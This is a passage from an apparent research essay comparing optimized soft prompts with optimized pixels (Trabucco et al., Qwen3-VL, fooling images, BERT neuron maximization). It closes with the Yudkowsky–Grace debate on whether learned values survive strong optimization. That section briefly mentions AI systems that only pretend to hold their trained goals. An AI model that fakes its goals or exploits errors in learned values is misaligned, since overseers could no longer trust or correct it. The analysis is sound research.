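Plots of the encoder's activations showed the same pattern. Through layer 16, the vectors clustered by anchor, and by layer 24 they clustered by target. The researchers conclude that the learned vectors "target the final layers", but part of this pattern follows from the cap. A vector close to "strawberry" is still similar to "strawberry" when it enters the first layer, and the difference takes several layers to grow. We would expect the same pattern if every layer amplified the difference a little, so it doesn't show that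 the last layers have a special weakness.

### Moving learned words between models

The three models have different embedding spaces, so Trabucco and colleagues fitted a linear map between each pair, using more than 40,000 shared tokens. If the rows of X and Y are the embeddings of the same tokens in the new and old models, the map is

T = (YᵀY)⁻¹YᵀX

They applied these maps to 1,200 prompts trained without a cap. For each pair of tasks, the table gives the best result among the four datasets as a share of the performance of prompts trained directly for the new task.

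| Trained for | Used for | Share of performance kept (%) | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Generation | 84 | PASCAL VOC |
| Generation | Classification | 59 | COCO |
| Detection | Generation | 30 | PASCAL VOC |
| Classification | Detection | 28 | ImageNet |
| Generation | Detection | 28 | ImageNet |
| Detection | Classification | 26 | COCO |

Most prompts transferred poorly even in these best cases, although the 84% result is an exception. Prompts trained for classification could make Stable Diffusion draw common things such as those in PASCAL VOC, but missed the details of the specific objects in DreamBooth. Capped prompts also generally transferred poorly. According to the earlier version of the study, a transferred vector tends to act like the nearest word that both models have, so whatever training added is lost.

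The maps worked well for ordinary words. The researchers fitted the maps without the anchor words and then transferred those words, which performed nearly as well as the new model's own embeddings in almost every case. A small neural network, which is a more flexible map, did slightly worse than the linear one on the learned prompts.

Anchor embeddings also transferred well after the researchers added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number. In an embedding of 768 numbers, that noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768, or 0.28, which is comparable to the length of a typical CLIP embedding. If the tested models have embeddings on a similar scale, a large random displacement barely affects a word. A trained displacement, however, can replace the word's meaning entirely even when it is no longer than half the distance to the nearest token.

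Trabucco and colleagues conclude from the noise test that the learned prompts fail to transfer mainly because they are adversarial. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the noisy embeddings only had to keep the anchor's meaning, which the map preserves well. A learned prompt transfers only if the map also preserves the small displacement that carries the new meaning, and even a modest error in the map could destroy that displacement.

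The paper also describes the displacements as specific to their anchors, but it reports no scores for adding one anchor's displacement to another anchor. A direct test would be to take the displacement that turns "cat" into a vase, add it to "candle", and look at what the model generates.

### The comparison with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. For instance, small changes to the pixels of a cat photograph can make a classifier label it a dog. Trabucco and colleagues consider their learned prompts "akin to an adversarial attack on the text encoder".

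Both methods use gradients to find a small displacement that has a large effect, while random displacements of similar size do little. Attacks on image classifiers commonly use the same procedure of taking a step and moving back inside a limit.

Adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others, so a learned prompt's poor transfer between models is limited evidence that the prompt resembles them. A prompt that works in only one model is specialized, but not necessarily adversarial.

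The results differ more than the methods. We can call the label "dog" an error because anyone can see that the photograph shows a cat, but only nearest-token projection gives a vector near "cat" the meaning "cat". The model draws a vase, the subject that the prompt was trained to produce, which is good evidence that the projection is wrong.

A generator can hardly draw a convincing vase without using what it learned about vases, but a classifier can output "dog" for an image with no recognizable dog features. This difference separates the two cases better than whether the result was intended, since an attacker can also choose the wrong label in advance. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that optimizing an image's pixels, instead of a prompt embedding, to match a text in ordinary CLIP produces adversarial noise.

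The learned prompts may therefore act as adversarial inputs that lead the text encoder to represent an ordinary concept. If so, the encoder's final output for the sombrero prompt should resemble its output for the word "sombrero". The activation plots show that different targets form separate clusters, but not how close those clusters are to the real words for the same targets. Measuring that distance would test the adversarial interpretation more directly than testing transfer does.

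### A vision-language model with meaningful neighbours

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* seems to contradict these results. It reports that learned vectors had meaningful neighbours and that replacing the vectors with those neighbours kept most of the gain from training. Its main experiments used Qwen3-VL-8B, a frozen language model that also accepts images, to detect objects in 20 specialized datasets, such as aerial photographs and industrial inspections. For each dataset, the researchers trained one to three vectors of 4,096 numbers each and placed them between the image and a text query naming the objects. Each vector started as the embedding of a space character, so that the prompt would initially change as little as possible.

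On a detection score from 0 to 100, the prompts raised the model's average from 10.8 to 14.2. The best version of LoRA also reached 14.2, but with about 24,000 times as many trained parameters. For nine of the datasets, the researchers then replaced each trained vector with the text token or the embedding of a small image patch nearest to it by cosine similarity. The table shows results for five of these datasets and the average over all nine.

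| Dataset | No prompt | Trained vectors | Nearest text tokens | Nearest image patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aerial-airport | 4.4 | 11.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| all-elements | 10.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| flir-camera-objects | 9.3 | 16.6 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| lacrosse-object-detection | 14.2 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| wb-prova | 27.6 | 28.8 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
| Average of nine datasets | 8.9 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 5.3 |

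These scores don't support the claim that the replacements kept most of the gain. The nearest text tokens kept about a third of the gain on the six datasets where they beat the frozen model, and about a quarter on average over all nine. On average, the nearest patches did worse than no prompt, and the model produced no usable detections with them on three datasets.

Even the partial success of the text tokens is hard to interpret, because they were close to the space character that training started from. The comparison doesn't include an untrained space character in the same position. An extra token between the image and the query might change the score regardless of what the vectors learned.

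The training gains also varied a lot between runs. The researchers retrained the prompts for eight of these datasets with two more random seeds. Across the eight, the original run averaged 14.0, the new runs 9.8 and 10.2, and the frozen model 10.0. One dataset, wb-prova, accounts for much of the drop. Without it, the original run averaged 11.9, the new runs 9.2 and 8.9, and the frozen model 7.5. The replacement test used prompts from single runs, so its percentages could change considerably with another seed.

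The image patches found near the prompts were meaningful only when the prompts were trained without the object's name in the query. The paper reports replacement scores only for prompts trained with the name, so nobody has tested whether the meaningful patches would work as substitutes.

The same paper's results for arithmetic prompts, which were trained on a text-only task, look much more like those of Trabucco and colleagues. The four prompts, for adding or multiplying one-digit or two-digit numbers, produced the right answer 86% to 100% of the time. All ten vectors in each of the four prompts had the same nearest token, a rare symbol from musical notation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the prompts for addition and multiplication had identical projections.

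### Differences in training

The two studies differ less than they first appear to. In both, the nearest text tokens mostly reflect where training started. The remaining difference is that some of the Qwen vectors had neighbours that showed the right object.

The most likely reason is that Qwen accepts image patches as input. Its patch embeddings sit in the same sequence as the text, so the frozen model has learned to use many vectors that match no word. A learned vector can match no word and still resemble a familiar kind of input, such as a patch that shows an airport. The text encoders that Trabucco and colleagues studied accept only tokens, so their learned vectors had no image patches to resemble.

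The cap also matters, because Trabucco and colleagues chose the nearest word in advance and kept the vector close to it, while the Qwen vectors could move freely. Experiments with the cap, like the GPT-2 experiments with the penalty, can't show how often ordinary training would produce such solutions. The uncapped prompts are a fairer comparison, and their poor transfer suggests that the cap is not the only cause.

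The starting points also differed. A vector that starts at "cat" has to override the meaning of a specific noun to produce a vase, and may do so with a displacement that works only near "cat". A space character has little meaning to override. Among the starting points tried with Qwen, the space had the highest average score over the nine datasets, at 12.4, compared with 9.6 for a description of the task. However, each score came from a single run, and the differences between seeds were just as large.

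Whether the object appeared among the neighbours probably depended on the task. In textual inversion, the learned word has to represent the whole subject, as the Qwen vectors did when the query left out the object's name. When the query already named the object, the vectors could improve detection in some other way.

An experiment on Qwen could separate these explanations. Researchers could leave out the target object's name, start a vector at a patch showing a different object, and cap its distance from that patch. If the vector still learned to detect the target, the patch embeddings would be as unreliable a guide to meaning as the word "cat" was for the vase. Training a second vector from the same patch without the cap would show whether it moves toward patches of the target.

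## Optimizing embeddings compared with optimizing pixels

Long before prompt tuning, researchers optimized the inputs of frozen image classifiers. The method, activation maximization, starts from an input x, often random noise, and looks for

x* = the x that maximizes f(x)

where f(x) is the score of a class or the activation of a neuron. When x is an image, gradient ascent adjusts the colour of every pixel, much as prompt tuning adjusts the numbers in a vector. The results range from static to recognizable animals, depending on how the classifier was trained and what limits the search has to respect. They also bear on a dispute about whether a concept that a network has learned can withstand strong optimization.

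### Unrecognizable images with high scores

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that two classifiers would label with high confidence. The classifiers were LeNet, which recognizes handwritten digits and misclassified 0.94% of test images, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They searched mainly by evolution, altering images at random and keeping those that scored higher. One version changed pixels independently. Another evolved a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

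Fewer than 50 rounds of evolution produced images that LeNet classified as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence, though none looked like a digit. AlexNet was harder to fool with independent pixels. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%. With patterned images, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. Gradient ascent on the pixels also produced mostly unrecognizable images that reached 99.99% confidence.

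The patterned images often contained some feature of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Many images repeated one feature, and confidence often fell slightly when the researchers erased some of the copies. They infer that the classifier had learned small and medium-sized features better than the overall structure of objects, since extra pairs of ears shouldn't raise its confidence that an image shows a fox.

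Different networks shared some of these features. A second ImageNet classifier with the same design but different starting weights gave about 64% of the images the same label as the first. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, gave the same label to about 19% of the images, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the cause is the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given image x, and need not estimate p(x), the probability of the image itself. A generative model of images and labels estimates the joint probability, p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x), which is low for any image unlike those in the data because p(x) is low.

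A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose that one measurement x distinguishes cats from dogs, which are equally common. It has a mean of −1 for cats and 1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The correct probability of "dog" is then

p(dog | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

At x = 1, the average for dogs, p(dog | x) is 88%. At x = 5, where there are almost no dogs, it is 99.995%, and it keeps rising with x. Maximizing p(dog | x) therefore leads away from every real dog, whereas maximizing p(x, dog) gives x = 1.

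The classifier's output in this example is correct, since an animal at x = 5 would almost certainly be a dog and not a cat. So an image that maximizes a classifier's confidence can be bizarre even if the classifier has learned the classes perfectly. The real fooling images probably also exploit classifier errors, since a person wouldn't accept them as members of the class.

Adding such images to the training data as a separate "fooling" class gave mixed results. For LeNet, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference, because evolution kept producing new fooling images. For the ImageNet classifier, a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the patterned images, including some made by other people, so it may not have learned much more about the objects.

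### Constraints on the search

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used GoogLeNet to study how to make optimized images readable. When they optimized images without constraints, they got noise and fine repetitive patterns that the network responded to strongly. They did not fully understand these patterns, but attributed them partly to layers that skip or merge neighbouring pixels, which create checkerboards in the gradient.

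They group the remedies into three families:

- frequency penalties, which discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step;
- random transformations, which shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so that the pattern has to work in all positions;
- learned priors, which use a second model, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic.

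The researchers optimized most of the images in the article for 2,560 steps, while shifting them by up to 16 pixels, rotating them by up to 5 degrees and resizing them by up to 5%. They also optimized each image as a sum of waves, scaled so that coarse patterns could develop as easily as fine ones. With these measures, the images from an ordinary classifier show recognizable curves, fur, several kinds of ball, animal faces and car bodies.

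These constraints add knowledge about pictures that the classifier may lack. Real photographs are mostly smooth, and a dog is still a dog when it moves a few pixels to the left. Olah and colleagues warn that a strong learned prior makes it unclear what came from the classifier and what came from the prior. Even the simple constraints have drawbacks, since a penalty on sharp differences also removes genuine edges.

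A readable image can still mislead about what a neuron detects. One optimized image seemed to show that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, but all shared a fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, so no single concept describes it.

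*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) questions the reliability of feature visualizations, partly because an optimized image may activate a neuron through a pathway that photographs never activate. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs, and someone adds a connection that activates it much more strongly when the image contains a particular teapot in colours that no photograph has. Activation maximization would produce an image of the teapot, even though the neuron would still respond only to dogs in ordinary photographs.

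### Classifiers trained to resist attack

Another approach changes the classifier and leaves the search almost unconstrained. In adversarial training, each step first looks for a small change δ to the training image that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. The goal is to find

the θ that minimizes the average, over images x with labels y, of the largest loss(x + δ, y) with |δ| ≤ ε

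where ε limits the size of the change. A classifier that has learned to ignore such changes is called robust.

Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images by maximizing the class scores of a robust classifier. Using one classifier per dataset, they also filled in missing parts of pictures, sharpened them and turned one kind of object into another. The classifier was trained only to label images, so readable results don't require a separate model of what images look like.

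Researchers disagree about the reason. *MAGIC* (2022) cites two accounts. In one, adversarial training makes the classifier learn more high-level features, which would mean that the robust classifier has better concepts. In the other, adversarial training keeps the gradients closer to the directions in which real images vary, so the robust classifier may have concepts similar to an ordinary classifier's but give the optimizer better directions. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) found that robust classifiers also guide image generators better than ordinary ones, which fits both accounts.

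### Maximizing neurons in BERT

Activation maximization is harder to apply to text than to images, because there is no gradual path from one word to another. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to build one by giving BERT a mixture of token embeddings at each position. They computed the mixture's weights by dividing the tokens' scores by a temperature and applying a softmax. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at temperature 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at temperature 0.1. Slowly lowering the temperature therefore concentrates the mixture on one token.

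The search started from sentences that already activated the chosen neuron strongly, yet it often ended with a lower activation than it began with. In one case, "hands" was the most activating word, but its weight was low early on and could not recover. The search ended with a choice between three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron much. For another neuron, "for" worked well but the tokens with the most similar embeddings did not, so the gradient gave the search little guidance.

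Bäuerle and Wexler had more success when they recorded a whole layer's activations for a sentence and searched for text that reproduced them. They recovered much of the sentence, especially from the early layers, and some of the wrong words were close in meaning to the originals, such as "venues" for "sites". Matching a full pattern of activations constrains the search more than maximizing a single number does.

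Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that optimization end at a real token. They gave BERT an input with one free position and optimized the embedding there for each of 924 neurons, without constraints. For comparison, they tried every vocabulary word in the same position.

| | Optimized vector | Most activating word |
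|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Mean cosine similarity to nearest word | 0.124 | 1 |
| Mean length | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The optimized vectors activated the neurons about 33 times as strongly as the best words did, although they were only 1.3 times as long. An optimized vector was about as close to its nearest word as "sofa" is to an unrelated word. In the same embedding space, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", and about half of the vocabulary falls between 0.1 and 0.2. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimized vector wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

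Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words, and they call the optimized vectors "maximally faithful" interpretations of the neurons. They also acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial inputs, like the noise that unconstrained optimization produces in images. The second description seems better supported. A vector that activates a neuron far more than any word does shows what the neuron can do, but it is weak evidence of the neuron's role when BERT reads text. The factor of 33 may also overstate the gap with language, since the researchers tested words in isolation and a full sentence might activate a neuron more.

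The results changed when they maximized groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they chose the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation by any word. They then optimized a vector to maximize the group's average activation.

| Neurons in group | Target word is nearest (%) | Similarity to target word | Activation by optimized vector | Activation by target word |
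|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.008 | 8.94 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 48 | 0.085 | 2.40 | 0.87 |
| 250 | 67 | 0.207 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| 450 | 65 | 0.266 | 1.16 | 0.69 |

With 250 neurons, the search recovered the right word in two thirds of cases. The researchers recognize that this is partly circular, because they chose the neurons by their response to the word. But success wasn't guaranteed, and with 10 neurons the search failed completely. Even the vectors that recovered the right word were mostly unlike it. For example, a vector optimized for "hilltop" had a similarity of only 0.28 to that word. Such vectors scored about twice as high as the words themselves on the measure being maximized.

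### Searching for fluent text

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched directly over real tokens in Pythia-12B. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, looks for a text t that maximizes

f(t) − λ · (average cross-entropy of t)

The average cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so it is low for fluent text. The weight λ sets the balance between fluency and activation. No single value suits every feature, so the method keeps eight texts, each selected with a different λ. In each round, it uses gradients to find promising token replacements, tries 32 single-token changes to each text, and keeps the best result for each λ.

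The researchers looked for 12-token texts that didn't contain the word "dog" but would make Pythia predict it next. A fairly fluent result, "animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your", made "dog" about three times as probable as any other token. A nearly random string that began "canine reading Bh triv" made it about 100 times as probable. "Dog" could plausibly come next in the fluent text, and the random one contains the obviously related word "canine".

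They also examined a neuron that responds to phrases for introducing examples. The search found that this neuron responded to "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple", and even more strongly to several such phrases in a row, as in "ie for example". At an ordinary level of fluency, the search produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those from the best passages in 500 million tokens of real text. These strings of phrases resemble the repeated fox ears in optimized images because extra copies of a feature raise the score in both cases.

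But much of the advantage over real text came from unnatural prompts. When the target was a random direction in the model's activations, unconstrained search beat a scan of 100 million tokens. Once the researchers limited cross-entropy to the normal range, the scan did slightly better. The search was also unreliable, and the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on the neuron for examples. Below an activation of 5, many unrelated texts activated the same neuron, so the clearest results show only its most extreme behaviour.

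### Pixels and embeddings compared

Failure is easier to notice in images than in embeddings. Any array of pixels can be displayed as a picture, so a person can see whether it shows static, a dog or something in between. Most embedding vectors correspond to no text, so nobody can look at one and judge whether it expresses "dog". People have to rely on its nearest words, its effect on the model or a translation, each of which can be wrong in a different way. This difference may be part of why soft prompts have a reputation for strangeness.

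Pixel values also have a fixed range, usually 0 to 255, while nothing limits the numbers in an embedding. But this difference can't be the main reason that optimized embeddings are unlike those of words. The fooling images all stayed within the permitted range, so limiting the range evidently doesn't keep an input natural, and the optimized BERT vectors were only slightly longer than word embeddings.

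Different classifiers can also take the same image as input, so Nguyen and colleagues could test directly whether an image that fooled one network fooled another. A soft prompt usually has to be converted before a second model can use it, and the conversion itself may make it fail. Poor transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a quirk in the original model for soft prompts than for images.

Most of the constraints used for images have rough counterparts for text.

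| Purpose | Images | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Make the input look natural | penalize sharp pixel differences, or use a learned image prior | penalize text that a language model finds improbable |
| Stay near a real example | limit the change to a photograph | limit the distance to real tokens |
| Work in varied settings | shift, rotate and resize at random | vary the sentence around the prompt |
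| Make the network less easy to exploit | train the classifier on altered images | train the model on altered embeddings |

For both pixels and embeddings, a nearby real example is a poor guide to what an optimized input will do, even when the input is kept close to it. An adversarial photograph and a wayward soft prompt each get their whole effect from a small displacement from the real example.

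Varying the setting looks more promising. Framed soft prompts, which have to work in several sentences, were easier for Gemma to describe, much as images that have to keep their effect under random shifts are easier for people to recognize. But a sentence frame probably imposes more structure than a shift of a few pixels, because it also indicates what kind of phrase belongs in the gap.

The objectives also differ. Activation maximization rewards ever higher scores, while prompt tuning usually minimizes error on a set of examples with different answers, so a soft prompt often doesn't maximize any single output or feature. For example, a prompt for grading film reviews can't just make "great" as probable as possible, because many reviews are bad. Textual inversion similarly optimizes a vector to match a set of photographs and doesn't reward exaggerating them.

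An optimized input can be strange for two reasons. The objective may push it to an extreme, as in the example with cats and dogs, or may leave many directions free, so that the input keeps whatever values the starting point or training noise gave it in those directions. Soft prompts mostly seem to be strange for the second reason. Inputs optimized to activate BERT neurons are probably strange for both reasons, since a single neuron constrains the input very little and the search pushes the neuron's activation as high as possible.

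### A like-for-like experiment

A fair comparison would optimize pixels and embeddings for the same concept in the same network, such as a vision-language model with a feature that responds both to photographs of dogs and to sentences about them. Researchers would maximize that feature in three separate searches, changing either the pixels of an image, free vectors in the text input, or real tokens. They would run each search with and without constraints, using the same number of steps each time.

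The researchers should also repeat every search with a second objective of bringing the feature only to the level that ordinary photographs or sentences produce. If free vectors still looked nothing like words, the freedom of the space would be enough to explain the difference. If the vectors became more word-like, the extreme objective would be partly responsible. To judge the results fairly, they could pass each optimized image or vector through the model and have people guess the concept from the model's descriptions.

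Baeumel and colleagues ran something close to the free-vector part of this experiment, and Thompson and colleagues the part with real tokens. But the two groups used different models, neither of which accepts images, and mostly studied neurons with no clear concept. Running the experiment on an adversarially trained language model would also be informative, because robust training had such a large effect on images. If its optimized vectors moved closer to words, the gap between embeddings and words would be partly due to how we train language models.

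### Whether a learned concept survives optimization

These experiments bear on Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. In one of his examples, a powerful AI whose goals include everything people value except boredom might fill the future with repetitions of a single perfect moment.

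Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this example sets a whole component of value to zero, which isn't the kind of mistake that machine learning tends to make. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but a generator trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Grace expects a system that learns values from many examples to make many small errors, much as people's values differ slightly, and she suggests that errors of this size may be harmless.

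The images from ordinary classifiers support Yudkowsky's position. LeNet misclassified fewer than 1% of real digits, yet a search easily found images on which it was confident and completely wrong. A small average error on familiar inputs evidently doesn't limit the error on inputs chosen by an optimizer. The repeated features also resemble the boredom example, since the classifier had apparently not learned that one pair of ears is enough.

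Grace's generator produces typical faces. It doesn't search for the most face-like image possible, as a system that used a learned score as its goal would. Suppose a learned measure of value is accurate for all but one in a million options, which it rates far too highly. A random sample of 1,000 options has about a 0.1% chance of including the bad one, so the measure will seem excellent in testing. A search through all million options for the highest score will always choose the bad one.

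But the fooling images are weaker evidence of fragility than they appear. A class probability measures how sure we can be that something is a dog, not how good a dog it is, so even a perfect measure can be highest for a very odd dog. If a score is supposed to measure value, however, its true maximum should be good by definition, so a strange maximum would have to come from an error in the score.

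Robust classifiers support Grace's side, because maximizing their scores produces recognizable objects, which shows that optimization doesn't inevitably turn a learned concept into something alien. But these classifiers needed special training, which relied on knowing in advance that tiny changes to pixels shouldn't matter. For human values, we have no comparable list of changes that can safely be ignored. "Recognizable" is also a low standard. A picture that is clearly of a dog may still show two tails, and a future that is recognizably good in most respects could still lack something important.

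Optimized embeddings provide less evidence for either side than optimized pixels do. The BERT vectors score far higher than any word and resemble none, but this is weak evidence of fragility because the target was a single neuron, which isn't a learned concept of anything in particular, so the optimization had little to distort. With larger groups of neurons, the vectors often pointed to the right word, although they were still mostly unlike it and scored higher than it did.

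Soft prompts are somewhat reassuring in another way, because a strange input can still produce the result its designers wanted, at least when the training objective compares that result with real examples. A vector near "cat" made an image generator draw an ordinary vase, and a model given a prompt near a line of C++ graded reviews normally. Grace describes this situation, in which a system learns to imitate. These results are little evidence about systems that search for the highest value of a learned score, because prompt tuning rarely does that.

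Both sides have trouble extending these experiments to human values. Anyone can check a face in a second, but people disagree about which futures are good and can't inspect one before it happens. There are also millions of photographs of faces to learn from, but no reliably rated examples of unfamiliar futures. An optimizer might also find strange maxima in human judgment if it could search it as thoroughly as it can search a frozen network.

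An AI system may also understand values without acting on them, since a network can contain an accurate concept that doesn't guide its behaviour. Grace excludes from her argument systems that only pretend to have the goals they were trained for. It is also unclear whether future systems will search for extremes. Grace points out that true maximization is computationally intractable, and she thinks many useful systems could be much less single-minded. A system that chose among familiar plans would have fewer chances to exploit errors in its learned values, though it would also miss any better plan that was unfamiliar.
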